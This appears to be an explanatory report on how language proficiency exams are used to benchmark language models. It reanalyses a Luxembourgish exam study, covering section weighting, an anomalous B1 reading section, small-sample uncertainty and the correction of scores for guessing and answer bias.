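# Item-level artefacts in language exams used to test language models

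## What a language exam measures and how models come to sit one

A language exam estimates how well a person knows a language, usually a foreign one. Universities, employers and immigration offices rely on the results. In recent years researchers have also given these exams to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply. The model answers the questions, a program counts the correct answers, and the researchers report the percentage as a measure of how well the model knows a language such as Luxembourgish or Greek.

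Whether a model's percentage score reflects its command of the language depends on the questions. Exam writers designed them for human learners and tested them on learners, and a model can get a question right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with the language.

### The parts of an exam

Most exams have sections on reading, listening, grammar and vocabulary, and often on writing and speaking as well. These sections overlap in what they test. The Association of Language Testers in Europe points out in the Council of Europe's *Manual for Language Test Development and Examining* (2026) that testers often cannot tell which competence a question draws on. A gap-fill grammar question also requires some vocabulary, since the learner has to understand the sentence around the gap.

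An item is a question that earns its own mark, and exams are scored item by item. A paragraph with five gaps counts as five items. Each item has a question text, called the stem, followed by either a list of options or a space for an answer. The correct option is called the key, and the wrong options are called distractors.

Here are invented examples of the four common types. The true/false and multiple-choice items go with this notice, which serves as the reading passage:

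> Mill Street Pool. No swimming on Mondays. Tuesday to Sunday, 9 am to 8 pm. Children under six swim free with an adult.

| Type | Stem | Options | Key | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | You can swim here on Monday evening. | True; False | False | True |
| Multiple choice | Who can swim without paying? | A: a girl of five with her father; B: a girl of eight with her mother; C: a man alone on a Tuesday | A | B and C |
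| Gap-fill | She has lived in Lisbon ___ 2019. | None; the learner writes a word | since | None |
| Matching | Ana works until six and wants to learn to cook. Which class suits her? | A: baking, Tuesdays at 10 am; B: soups and stews, Thursdays at 7 pm; C: chess, Mondays at 8 pm | B | A and C |

If the gap-fill item offered a list of options (for, since, ago), it would work as a multiple-choice item. In a matching task, several stems normally share one list of options, so the baking class, which is wrong for Ana, may be the correct answer for someone else. Real exams add options that match none of the stems. Cambridge English's *Linguaskill Reading* (2024), which describes an online English test, includes a task in which candidates fill five gaps in a long text by choosing from eight sentences, three of which don't fit any gap.

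### How an exam gets its level

The level printed on an exam, its nominal level, usually comes from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe published in 2001. The framework has six main levels, A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2, running from beginner to mastery. Short descriptors state what a person at each level can do. An A1 reader "can understand very short, simple texts a single phrase at a time", while a C2 reader can understand long, complex texts and notice fine differences of style and unstated meaning. Because the descriptors describe people, they do not fix how hard any particular question is, and the Council of Europe tells testers that they need to do more than adopt the descriptors to define levels for a test.

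Writing an exam starts with a specification, a document that sets the exam's content, task types and intended level. Item writers follow it, and at Cambridge English they also consult six CEFR scales, including those for vocabulary range and for reading for information and argument. The tasks also depend on the intended level. A text with multiple-choice gaps offers three options per gap at B1 and four from B2 upwards, and the task of comparing four texts on one topic appears only from B2.

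So far the level is just the writers' intention. Testers then try the items on learners and compute each item's facility value, the share of test takers who answer it correctly. In *The Reading Tests*, Cseresznyés describes a trial in Hungary, where secondary-school pupils in Years 10 and 12 answered draft reading tasks for a new school-leaving exam in English. One task, a magazine text about penguins with ten clauses and phrases cut out, was aimed at the Basic level. Pupils got 83% right on average, which Cseresznyés thought might be easy even for Basic, and single items ranged from 66% to 94%. A task aimed at Intermediate was harder, as intended, with an average of 54%. But Year 10 pupils did very slightly better on it than Year 12 pupils (54.6% against 53.9%), so two more years of school had not raised the score, although the task separated good readers from poor ones very well.

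A facility value depends on who happened to sit the trial. To get round this, testers often fit a statistical model that puts people and items on one scale. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a person of ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A person one unit higher has a 73% chance, and a person two units higher has an 88% chance. Specialists cited by the Council of Europe put the minimum number of people needed to estimate the difficulties at 100 or at 200, and others doubt that even 350 guarantees stable estimates. The finished scale has no levels marked on it, so somebody still has to decide where B1 ends and B2 begins.

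Panels of experts set cut scores, the lowest totals that earn a given level. The Council of Europe's *Relating Language Examinations to the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* (2009) is a manual for the whole procedure. The experts study the framework, describe the exam in its terms and train on sample performances before they set cut scores, and they gather evidence throughout that the result is sound. The Tucker-Angoff method is one of the most widely used ways to set a cut score. Each panel member imagines a borderline person, such as someone who has only just reached B1, and estimates for every item how many of 100 such people would answer correctly. Dividing each estimate by 100 and adding up the results gives the total that the panel member expects a borderline person to score. The panel's average is then rounded to give the cut score. In the manual's example, with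 15 experts and 50 items, one expert arrives at 17.48 and another at 19.52. If the panel's average is 18.52, the cut score has to be 18 or 19, and the choice depends on whether it is worse to pass people who fall short of the level or to fail people who have reached it.

Another method may give a different cut score for the same exam. Teachers can sort students they know well into B1 and B2, and testers can then look for the score that best separates the two groups. In the manual's example, which uses artificial data for 400 students, the midpoint between the two groups' averages is 25.51. A cut score of 22 misplaces fewer students than that midpoint would, but it still misplaces 31.

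No central body checks the link between exams and CEFR levels. The Council of Europe says on its page *Relating examinations to the CEFR* that verifying this link is not its role. It also cautions in the 2009 manual that two exams "at Level B2" may differ considerably, because B2 is a wide band and providers can set the pass mark at different points within it.

A level therefore applies to the total score on a whole test, not to a single item, when the test is taken by people like those for whom the testers set the level. In the panel example, one expert gives the borderline person a 72% chance of answering one item correctly and a 21% chance on another, and both items count towards the same cut score. Learners with different first languages also find different items hard, which testers accept as a natural part of measuring proficiency. A language model differs from the pupils in a Hungarian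 classroom more than any of those learners do, and a trial on pupils gives no direct information about which items a model will get wrong.

### Why researchers give exams to models

The main attraction of these exams is that they already exist. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark for Polish (a fixed set of questions for comparing models), argues that existing exams for humans are a cost-effective source of questions. An exam also comes with a marking key and a set of levels that people outside the field recognise.

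The argument is strongest for languages with few other tests. Developers train most models mainly on English and a few other big languages, and researchers may find almost nothing to test how a model handles a small one. This is why Lothritz and Cabot (2025), in *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, used the official exams for Luxembourgish, a language with nearly 600,000 speakers. *LuxIT* (2025) uses the same exams to see whether extra training on Luxembourgish helps small models. It gives another reason to use them, which is that they are not public and so are unlikely to appear in the Wikipedia and news texts used for that training.

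Larger languages have exam benchmarks too. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Tests of Spanish as a Foreign Language* (2024) uses 100 questions modelled on three exams for non-native speakers. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) presents two sets of Greek exam questions that cover Greek language and other subjects. Some of its questions require a word or short phrase, and others require a full written answer, which a second model grades.

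Evaluators copy the exam items into plain text and put an instruction in front of them, such as a request to reply with the letter of the correct option. A program compares the model's replies with the answer key and calculates accuracy, the percentage of items correct. Lothritz and Cabot report accuracy for each level. Evaluators usually leave out the cut score, the total the exam provider requires for a pass, so a score of 60% on a B2 exam doesn't by itself show whether the model passed.

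Testers would consider giving a language exam to a model a new use of the test, and they hold that each use needs its own evidence. The Council of Europe gives the example of an Italian test that measures school pupils' progress between A1 and A2. The test would be less valid for screening job candidates, even for a job that requires A2, and less valid still for choosing a university teacher of advanced Italian. The questions stay the same in all three cases, but the conclusion people draw from the score changes. Going from "this learner reads at B1" to "this model reads at B1" is a much bigger change than either of those.

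### Artefacts

An artefact is a feature of an item or a test that changes the chance of a correct answer for reasons other than the ability the test claims to measure. The third item of the Hungarian penguin task had one. Its facility value was 93%, which Cseresznyés traced to the options. The gap needed a whole sentence, and only one option contained a whole sentence. A pupil who noticed that could fill the gap without following the text.

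Such an artefact inflates the score. Suppose that 20 items in a 100-item exam contain a cue like this, and that a model knows enough Luxembourgish to answer 55% of items correctly without cues. If it uses every cue, it gets 44 of the 80 clean items and all 20 of the others right, so it scores 64 instead of 55.

Deflation is the opposite, a score that is too low. It can happen when a model gives the right answer within a sentence of explanation and a marking program designed for one-word answers counts it as wrong. The evaluation in *Pass or Fail?* includes a step to guard against this.

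Disorder is a wrong ranking of models or levels. The model that scored 64 ranks above a better model that can answer 60% of the items but does not use the cues, and so scores 60. Levels can also change places. If a model can answer 70% of a B1 exam and 60% of a B2 exam without cues, but 30% of the B2 items carry a cue that it uses, it scores 70% at B1 and 72% at B2, and the harder exam looks easier. Inflation that affects all models equally does not change their order, so it is acceptable to a developer who only has to choose between two of them, but not to anyone who wants to claim that a model reads at B2.

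Testing theorists described the same problem in people long before anyone gave language exams to models. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) starts from the construct, the ability a test is supposed to measure, and distinguishes two ways that something else can affect the score. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high when stray clues in an item let some people answer correctly, or when some readers already know the passage well. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low when the task demands something extra, as when a test of subject knowledge is written in such hard prose that poor readers fail it. These correspond to inflation and deflation, and disorder follows when either one affects models or levels unevenly.

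Messick names another fault, construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. An exam benchmark without writing or speaking has this fault when it is used to measure knowledge of a language, and fixing individual items will not correct it.

Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. A model may work out a Luxembourgish word from a related German one, as a human reader may. This looks like a legitimate part of the skill if the claim is that the model can read Luxembourgish texts, but much more like an artefact if the claim is that it has learned Luxembourgish vocabulary. The claim therefore has to be settled before any checks can test it.

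The checks differ in what they require. Splitting the total by section and level requires only the detailed results, and correcting for blind guessing also requires the number of options per item. The next checks examine the items themselves. One removes the passage and counts how many reading items the model still gets right, another tests whether simple word matching between passage and options finds the correct option, and a third shows the model the options without the question. A comparison with the original exam then shows what changed when it became a benchmark. Checking whether the nominal level holds for a model comes last because it requires the most, including data on how human learners answered the same items.

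## Breaking the total down by section and level

A model's total on an exam is an average of its section scores, and each section counts in proportion to the number of items it has. If the first section has n₁ of the exam's N items and the model gets a share p₁ of them right, and so on for the other sections, then

total = (n₁/N) × p₁ + (n₂/N) × p₂ + …

Exam writers set the weights n/N by choosing how many questions to write for each section. A model that is better at vocabulary than grammar therefore gets a higher total on an exam with a larger share of vocabulary questions, even though its language ability is the same.

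The mix of sections can decide which of two models scores higher. Lothritz and Cabot report that, in Luxembourgish, DeepSeek-R1 got 93.5% of the vocabulary items and 73.9% of the grammar items right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 89.0% and 81.8%. On an exam split evenly between the two kinds of item, Claude would score 85.4% and DeepSeek-R1 83.7%. With 80% vocabulary and 20% grammar, DeepSeek-R1 would lead by 89.6% to 87.6%. DeepSeek-R1 leads whenever vocabulary makes up more than about 64% of the exam.

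A change in the mix of sections between levels can also hide a drop in ability. Suppose a B1 exam has 20 vocabulary and 80 grammar items, and a B2 exam has 80 vocabulary and 20 grammar items. A model that gets 90% of vocabulary and 60% of grammar right at B1 scores 66% in total. If it gets 85% and 55% right at B2, it does worse in both sections, but its total rises to 79%.

Anyone who needs a single figure can avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, for example by counting every section equally at every level. That makes levels comparable, but the choice of weights still depends on what the score is for. Lothritz and Cabot point out that a model that detects hate speech in an online forum doesn't need a perfect grasp of obscure grammar rules, and they suggest including only the relevant kinds of question in its exam.

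### The Luxembourgish study

The exams came from the Institut National des Langues Luxembourg. There is one for each of the six levels, with sections on vocabulary, grammar, reading and listening. Lothritz and Cabot gave the models written transcripts instead of audio, so they call the listening section conversation comprehension. Each section has 25 to 27 items, except grammar at B2, which has 33, and at C1, which has 28. Some of the original questions were open gap-fills, which one of the researchers turned into multiple-choice items.

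Every model got the same instruction to choose the option that best filled a blank and reply with only that option. The items came in random order. Lothritz and Cabot corrected small typing errors in the replies before comparing them with the key, and counted a reply as invalid if it differed too much from the options or could have meant more than one of them.

They tested 45 models, from half a billion to 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Only the largest models did well throughout. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, Lothritz and Cabot judged GLM 4 the best overall, and it went from 54.8% at A1 to 34.0% at C2. The models between 15 and 200 billion parameters mostly scored below what blind guessing would give, which points to a fault in the testing and not in their Luxembourgish. These are the totals, in per cent, of the five strongest models,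 including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and two that OpenAI built for ChatGPT:

| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.3 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 77.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 84.8 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 72.4 | 82.5 |

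Scores fall as the level rises, as they should if the levels reflect difficulty for models, except that all five models do better at B2 than at B1. Lothritz and Cabot noted that most models did better at B2. Of all 45 models, 23 scored higher at B2, 18 scored lower and four scored the same. Two of the 18 are small Gemma 2 models that fell from 30.1% and 39.8% at B1 to exactly zero at B2, which looks like a failed run. Seven of the eight largest models did better at B2.

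Lothritz and Cabot found the models surprisingly good at the B2 reading questions and wrote that it was unclear why. They published the study in March 2026 with Laura Bernardy as third author, but this finding and the figures here come from the 2025 version.

### The odd section is at B1

The 2025 paper has an appendix with each model's percentage for every section at every level. It gives only percentages, so the item counts below, and everything worked out from them, are this report's own calculations.

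Gemini's results at the two levels convert into these counts:

| Section | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 23 of 25 | 25 of 27 |
| Grammar | 22 of 26 | 22 of 33 |
| Reading | 11 of 26 | 21 of 26 |
| Conversation | 22 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Total | 78 of 103 (75.7%) | 91 of 112 (81.3%) |

Only reading improves from B1 to B2, from 11 correct answers to 21. Vocabulary and conversation barely change, and grammar gets worse. The mix of sections doesn't explain the rise in Gemini's total. B2 has more grammar items than B1, and grammar is Gemini's weakest section at that level, which lowers its B2 total. With the B1 proportions, that total would be 82.0% instead of 81.3%.

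For the other four models, the reading count follows by subtraction. Claude got 84 of the 103 B1 items right, of which 25 were vocabulary, 24 grammar and 25 conversation, which leaves 10 for reading. The same subtraction at B2 leaves 22. These are the reading scores of all five models, out of 26 items at each level:

| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 23 | 10 | 22 | 21 | 18 |
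| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 18 | 10 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 21 | 11 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 20 | 11 | 22 | 19 | 19 |

Together, the five models answered 79% of the reading items correctly at A2, 82% at B2 and 77% at C1, but only 40% at B1. The B2 score is close to the A2 and C1 scores, so the result to explain is the low B1 score rather than the higher B2 score.

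Without reading, the levels fall back into order. These are the percentages of the remaining items that each model got right:

| Model | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.6 | 96.1 | 89.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.0 | 96.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 93.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.9 | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 74.4 |

All five now do worse at B2 than at B1, as the printed levels would predict. Further down, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B still does slightly better at B2 without reading (58.1% against 57.1%), and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, does much better (52.3% against 41.6%).

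The breakdown also changes a publicly reported conclusion. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST), where Lothritz and Cabot work, launched a public leaderboard based on these exams in April 2025. In the announcement by LIST (2025), Lothritz said that many of the 54 models tested could handle A1 or A2 but that performance "dropped sharply at B1 and B2". That may well be true of the smaller models. For the five strongest, however, the drop from A2 to B1 comes entirely from reading, and four of them score higher at B1 than at A2 without the reading section.

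Readers who have only the totals can still catch such a problem by comparing neighbouring levels. Silicon Luxembourg's *How Well Does AI Speak Luxembourgish?* (2025) reported that scores decline as the level rises, although its table shows Claude at 81.55% at B1 and 88.39% at B2. Lothritz and Cabot list 102 items at B1, including 25 for reading, but 81.55% matches 84 correct answers out of 103 and no whole number out of 102. Gemini's 42.3% in reading likewise matches 11 out of 26 and no whole number out of 25. The exams therefore seem to have 631 items, not the 630 that Lothritz and Cabot report, while *LuxIT* counts 629 for the same exams.

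### What might be wrong with the B1 reading section

The weaker models' results make it unlikely that the B1 reading section is simply harder than its level suggests, with difficult texts or subtle questions. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, got 13 of the 26 reading items right at B2, against GPT-4o's 21. At B1 it got 11, against GPT-4o's 10. Le Chat got 9 at B1 and the large Llama model 7, so GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, was only one item ahead of Le Chat, one of the weakest of the large ones. A hard section should still separate better readers from worse ones, unless it is so hard that everybody guesses. These five models got between 16 and 21 items right in the C1 and C2 reading sections, so it would be strange if B1 texts reduced them to guessing.

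A faulty section would explain the pattern better. The key may be wrong for a run of items, or passages may have gone missing or been attached to the wrong questions when the researchers prepared the exam. The models' answers to each item would help to tell these errors apart. If the key were wrong, the strong models would mostly agree with one another and disagree with the key. If a passage were missing, they would agree less, because each would be guessing or using general knowledge.

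LIST's *Schwätzt AI Lëtzebuergesch?* (2025), on an early round of testing with exams from A1 to B2, reports that almost all models got many of the same questions wrong, with broadly similar answers. This fits the first possibility, though LIST attributed most of the mistakes to misread context. It didn't name the sections or levels involved, and models trained on similar texts may well share mistakes even when the answer key is right. Still, it would be worth having a Luxembourgish speaker reread any question that nearly every strong model answers in the same "wrong" way.

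The paper itself contains a second clue. Another of its tables gives each model's score per section over all six levels together. For vocabulary and grammar, that table agrees exactly with the level-by-level appendix for all five models. For the two comprehension sections, it does not:

| Model | Correct comprehension answers, from the section table | From the level-by-level appendix | Difference |
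|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 259 | 248 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 256 | 245 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 264 | 254 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 249 | 240 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 252 | 245 | 7 |

If all the extra correct answers came from B1 reading, each of the five models would have between 18 and 21 items correct in that section, in line with A2 and B2. That would happen if someone had corrected the B1 reading scores for one table but not the other. This is a guess that the percentages alone can't confirm.

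The two tables also disagree about which comprehension section is easier. In the section table, all five models do better in reading than in conversation, and Lothritz and Cabot conclude that large models are significantly better at reading. In the appendix, all five do better in conversation. An error in B1 reading can't explain the whole difference. Claude has 110 correct reading answers outside B1 in the appendix, so a perfect B1 section would bring it to 136, but the section table implies 137. Some items must therefore count as reading in one table and as conversation in the other. The weak B1 section may even be the conversation section under the wrong label.

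Outsiders can't easily resolve this without access to the exams, and Lothritz, Cabot and Bernardy (2026) state in *Responsible NLP Checklist* that they did not share the models' exact outputs. Anyone with access could start with the 26 items, their key and the replies of two or three strong models, which would perhaps take an afternoon.

### How little 26 items can settle

A section score is also uncertain because the section holds only a sample of the questions that could have been in it. Another 26 reading items at the same level would give a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, a range calculated so that, over many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges contain the true rate, meaning the share the model would get right on an endless supply of similar items. For a model that gets a share p of n items right, the Wilson interval, which works well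 for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For Gemini's 11 of 26 at B1, this gives a range of 26% to 61%, and for its 21 of 26 at B2, 62% to 91%. So a score of 81% on a section this size is compatible with a model that gets fewer than two in three such items right, or one that gets nine in ten.

The gap between the two sections is 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 63. Something is therefore different about the B1 section, although the size of the difference is quite uncertain. The totals show the difference less clearly. Gemini's total rises by 5.5 points from B1 to B2, but the interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 17, so a rise in a single model's total between levels could easily be chance.

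The agreement among the five models rules out a random slip by one of them. But all five answered the same 26 questions, so any peculiarity of those questions affects all five scores, and the results can't be treated as a sample of 130 items. Searching a table for its strangest cell is also risky. Six levels and four sections make 24 cells per model, and about one in twenty 95% intervals misses the true rate, so one of the 24 will typically mislead. The B1 reading gap is too wide for chance to be a likely explanation, but chance could plausibly explain a gap of three or four items.

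Several reading items usually share one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may lose all of them at once. They therefore carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of items per passage and r measures how strongly results on items from the same passage are correlated. With five items per passage and r = 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so 26 items carry about as much information as 14 unrelated ones. For a score near 80%, the margin of error grows from about ±15 points to about ±20.

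Comparing two models on the same section is just as hard. At A2, Claude got 23 reading items right and GPT-3.5 got 18. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if Claude got all of GPT-3.5's 18 items right and five more. Even then, if two equally able models differed on five items, the same model would get all five right about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if each model got some items right that the other missed.

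The margin of error shrinks slowly as items are added. Measuring a score near 80% to within 5 points either way takes about 246 items, more than nine times as many as one of these sections has. This matters for work like *LuxIT*, where the gains from extra training may be modest. For a model that gets 40% right, the margin is about 4 points either way on all 629 items, 9 points on one level and 19 points on one section of one level. Each further breakdown loses precision, so breaking down the total is better for spotting large oddities than for ranking models.

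Lothritz and Cabot broke the items down further into 19 overlapping categories, such as idioms, verb tenses and cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the items and the researchers reviewed its work. Some categories are very small, with only nine items on adjectives and six on words that exist only in Luxembourgish. The paper lists adjectives among the hardest grammar topics for large models, but a score of five out of nine has a confidence interval of 27% to 81%. DeepSeek-R1's 100% on the exclusively Luxembourgish words is six out of six, and its interval starts at 61%. The broader finding, that models do worse on idioms and native words than on other vocabulary, is plausible and fits the idea that they rely on related languages, but the evidence for it is limited.

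### A perfect score at C2

Another oddity is that DeepSeek-R1 did better in vocabulary and grammar at C2 than at C1. It got 21 of 26 vocabulary items and 18 of 28 grammar items right at C1, and all 25 and all 26 at C2. Its reading score stayed the same, and its conversation score fell from 18 of 25 to 15 of 26. The next best C2 scores were 19 of 25 in vocabulary, by GPT-3.5, and 19 of 26 in grammar, by Claude.

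Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since even a model with an 80% chance on every item would get 51 in a row right only about once in 88,000 attempts. The score also affects the ranking. DeepSeek-R1's 82.5% is the best C2 result in the study, but if it had answered these two sections at its C1 rates, its C2 total would have been about 69%, level with Claude's.

The questions seem a less likely cause of this gap than of the B1 reading gap, because the other models scored about as expected on them. DeepSeek-R1 may be using a cue in the options that the other models miss, but a problem specific to its run seems more likely, such as answers accidentally left in the prompt or a mistake in copying the results. Reading its replies to those 51 items beside the exact prompts would probably show which explanation is right.

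Sudden drops need a similar check. The large Llama model got 24 of 26 vocabulary items right at A1, only 7 of 26 at A2 and then 19 of 25 at B1. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 all got 26 of 26 on the same A2 items, so the items were not hard. The Llama model's A2 run is worth rechecking before concluding that the model lacks basic words.

### Newer models on the same exams

The newest of these models date from early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. LIST's *Test your model* page links to the leaderboard, but *Tools and Results for Trustworthy AI*, from LIST's annual report for 2025, still describes the original 54 models. The scores above therefore don't show how well current models know Luxembourgish.

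A fault in the exam, however, would also affect new models. If models keep getting about 10 of the 26 B1 reading items right, however capable they are, a model that answered every other B1 item correctly would score 87 of 103, or 84.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 84. Better models would then seem to stop improving at B1 just short of 85%, while their B2 scores kept rising.

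## Correcting for guessing

The comparisons so far have treated 80% in reading and 80% in vocabulary as equally good, but guessing earns more marks on some items than on others. A model that knows no Luxembourgish would, on average, get half of all true/false items right by guessing.

The score that blind guessing earns on average is the chance floor. On an item with k options a guesser hits the key with probability 1/k, so the floor is 50% for true/false items, 33.3% for three options and 25% for four. A section that mixes item types has the average of its items' floors:

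c = (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/k_N) / N

The Luxembourgish exams have 310 reading and conversation comprehension items, of which Lothritz and Cabot list 152 as true/false. They call the others simple or complex, depending on how much of the text the reader has to understand. Complex items have three or four options, but the paper doesn't give the number for simple ones. Random guessing would score (76 + 39.5)/310, or 37%, on average if the other 158 items all have four options, and 41.5% if they all have three. For vocabulary items with four options, it would score 25%.

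Individual guessers can score above or below the average expected by chance. On a section of 26 true/false items, about 4% of blind guessers would get 18 or more right, a score of at least 69%.

### The formula

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a share c of the second, so its score is p = s + (1 − s) × c. Solving for s gives the usual correction:

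s = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The same correction works with counts of right and wrong answers. A blind guesser on four-option items makes one lucky guess for every three wrong ones. If a model gets 70 of 100 such items right and 30 wrong, the 30 wrong answers suggest 10 lucky ones, which leaves 60 that it knew. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per item, the corrected score is

(R − W/(k − 1)) / N

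*STEER-ME* (2025), a microeconomics benchmark, corrects for guessing by giving one point for a right answer and deducting 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of answer options. On true/false items each wrong answer cancels a right one, so 70 right and 30 wrong answers give a score of 40%.

The two formulas agree only if the model answers every item. Take a model that gets 40 of 100 four-option items right and 10 wrong, and whose other 50 replies match none of the options. The first formula counts those 50 as wrong and gives 20%. The second gives 37% if the evaluator leaves them out of W. Evaluators should therefore report invalid replies separately.

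When every item has the same number of options and every reply is valid, the correction never changes the order of two models on the same items. It matters when comparing sections, levels or item types. GLM 4, the best of the small models in the Luxembourgish study, got 50.3% of the vocabulary items and 50.0% of the comprehension items right. After correction, its vocabulary score is 34% and its comprehension score is 20%, or 15% if the other comprehension items have three options.

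Different guessing floors can't explain the weak B1 reading section, though. Even if every B1 reading item had four options and every B2 item were true/false, correcting for guessing would lower the five strongest models' joint scores from 40% to 20% on B1 and from 82% to 65% on B2.

### True/false items in the Luxembourgish exams

The study's breakdown by item type shows how much the correction can matter. These are the scores of its eight largest models, in per cent:

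| Model | True/false | Corrected | Complex | Corrected, four options | Corrected, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 67.1 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.9 | 61.8 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.6 | 59.2 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.8 | 23.7 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 72.7 |
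| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.9 | 11.8 | 59.1 | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Le Chat | 39.5 | −21.1 | 47.0 | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Lothritz and Cabot regarded complex items as harder than true/false items because of their extra options. Before correction, three of the eight models score slightly lower on complex items, but after correction all eight score lower on true/false. GPT-4o mini has the largest gap. The correction cuts its true/false score from 61.8% to about 24%, while its score on complex items stays above 70%.

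The correction also widens the margin of error because it divides by 1 − c, where c is the probability of guessing correctly. For true/false items, this doubles the margin. GPT-4o mini answered 94 of 152 true/false items correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 54% to 69% before correction and 8% to 38% after. The interval for its complex items, corrected for four options, is 61% to 86%, so the gap between the two types is not due to chance.

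The item counts in the paper are inconsistent. Lothritz and Cabot list 72 simple items and 86 complex ones, but no whole number of correct answers out of 72 gives GPT-3.5's 88.6% on simple items, while 39 out of 44 does. Likewise, no whole number out of 86 gives GPT-4o mini's 81.8% on complex items, while 54 out of 66 does. The other percentages also fit 44 and 66, so the breakdown covers 262 comprehension items and leaves out 48. Subtracting the correct answers in the breakdown from the section totals shows that each of the five strongest models got between 34 and 36 of the missing items right. The missing items therefore look like ordinary ones that dropped out of the breakdown, though the paper doesn't explain how.

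The overall corrected score for these 262 items depends on the order of the steps. GPT-4o mini got 186 right, or 71.0%. Assuming four options for every simple and complex item, guessing would score 39.5% on average, and correcting the total gives 52%. Correcting each item and then averaging gives 47%. The first method weights each item in proportion to 1 − c, where c is the chance of guessing it correctly, so a true/false item has two thirds of the weight of a four-option item. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art whose questions vary in their number of options, uses the second method, which weights all items equally. Either method is defensible if the evaluator states which one they used.

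Qwen 2 0.5B, the smallest model in the study, is an extreme case. It got 64 of the 310 comprehension items right (20.6%), not far from its 26.5% in vocabulary. But 63 of those 64 were true/false items. It got only one of the other 158 items right, where blind guessing among four options would get about 40. The model was evidently not choosing among the options on those items, and most of its replies were probably invalid. Correcting the comprehension total for guessing gives −26%, which is too far below zero to fit the assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

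Evaluators can check their correction by running random answers through the marking program, which should give a score near zero. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, did this with a baseline that uses no language model. After correction, the baseline scored +4.3% and −0.2% on the first two levels and +6.2% on the third. The benchmark's developers traced the third-level score to an overly generous marking margin in one question template.

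### Models that lean towards one answer

The correction formula fits guessers who pick each option equally often. Many models favour one answer on true/false or yes/no items, so their score depends on how often that answer is correct.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, tested language models on 300 logic puzzles. They put either the right or a wrong solution into each question and asked whether it was the answer. GPT-4o was right 97.0% of the time when the correct reply was "false" and 67.7% when it was "true". Google's small Gemma 7B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 19.0% when the correct reply was "false" and 99.3% when it was "true".

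Gemma's corrected score depends on the mix of keys. On a test where 70% of the keys are "true", it would score 75%, which corrects to 50%. On a test where 30% are "true", it would score 43%, which corrects to −14%. Scoring the two kinds of item separately and averaging the two accuracies removes this dependence. Gemma then gets 59.2%, or 18% after correction. A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly 50%, or zero after correction.

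Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, are stricter. They compute accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and report the lower of the two. They asked 29 models 14,320 yes/no questions in English about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". Qwen 3 0.6B scored 54.8% overall by answering "yes" nearly every time. It got about 94% of the "yes" questions right and under 10% of the "no" questions. Only nine models had a lower score above 50%, among them Claude Opus 4.7 with 57.0%. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so models that reason before they answer may be less biased towards one answer.

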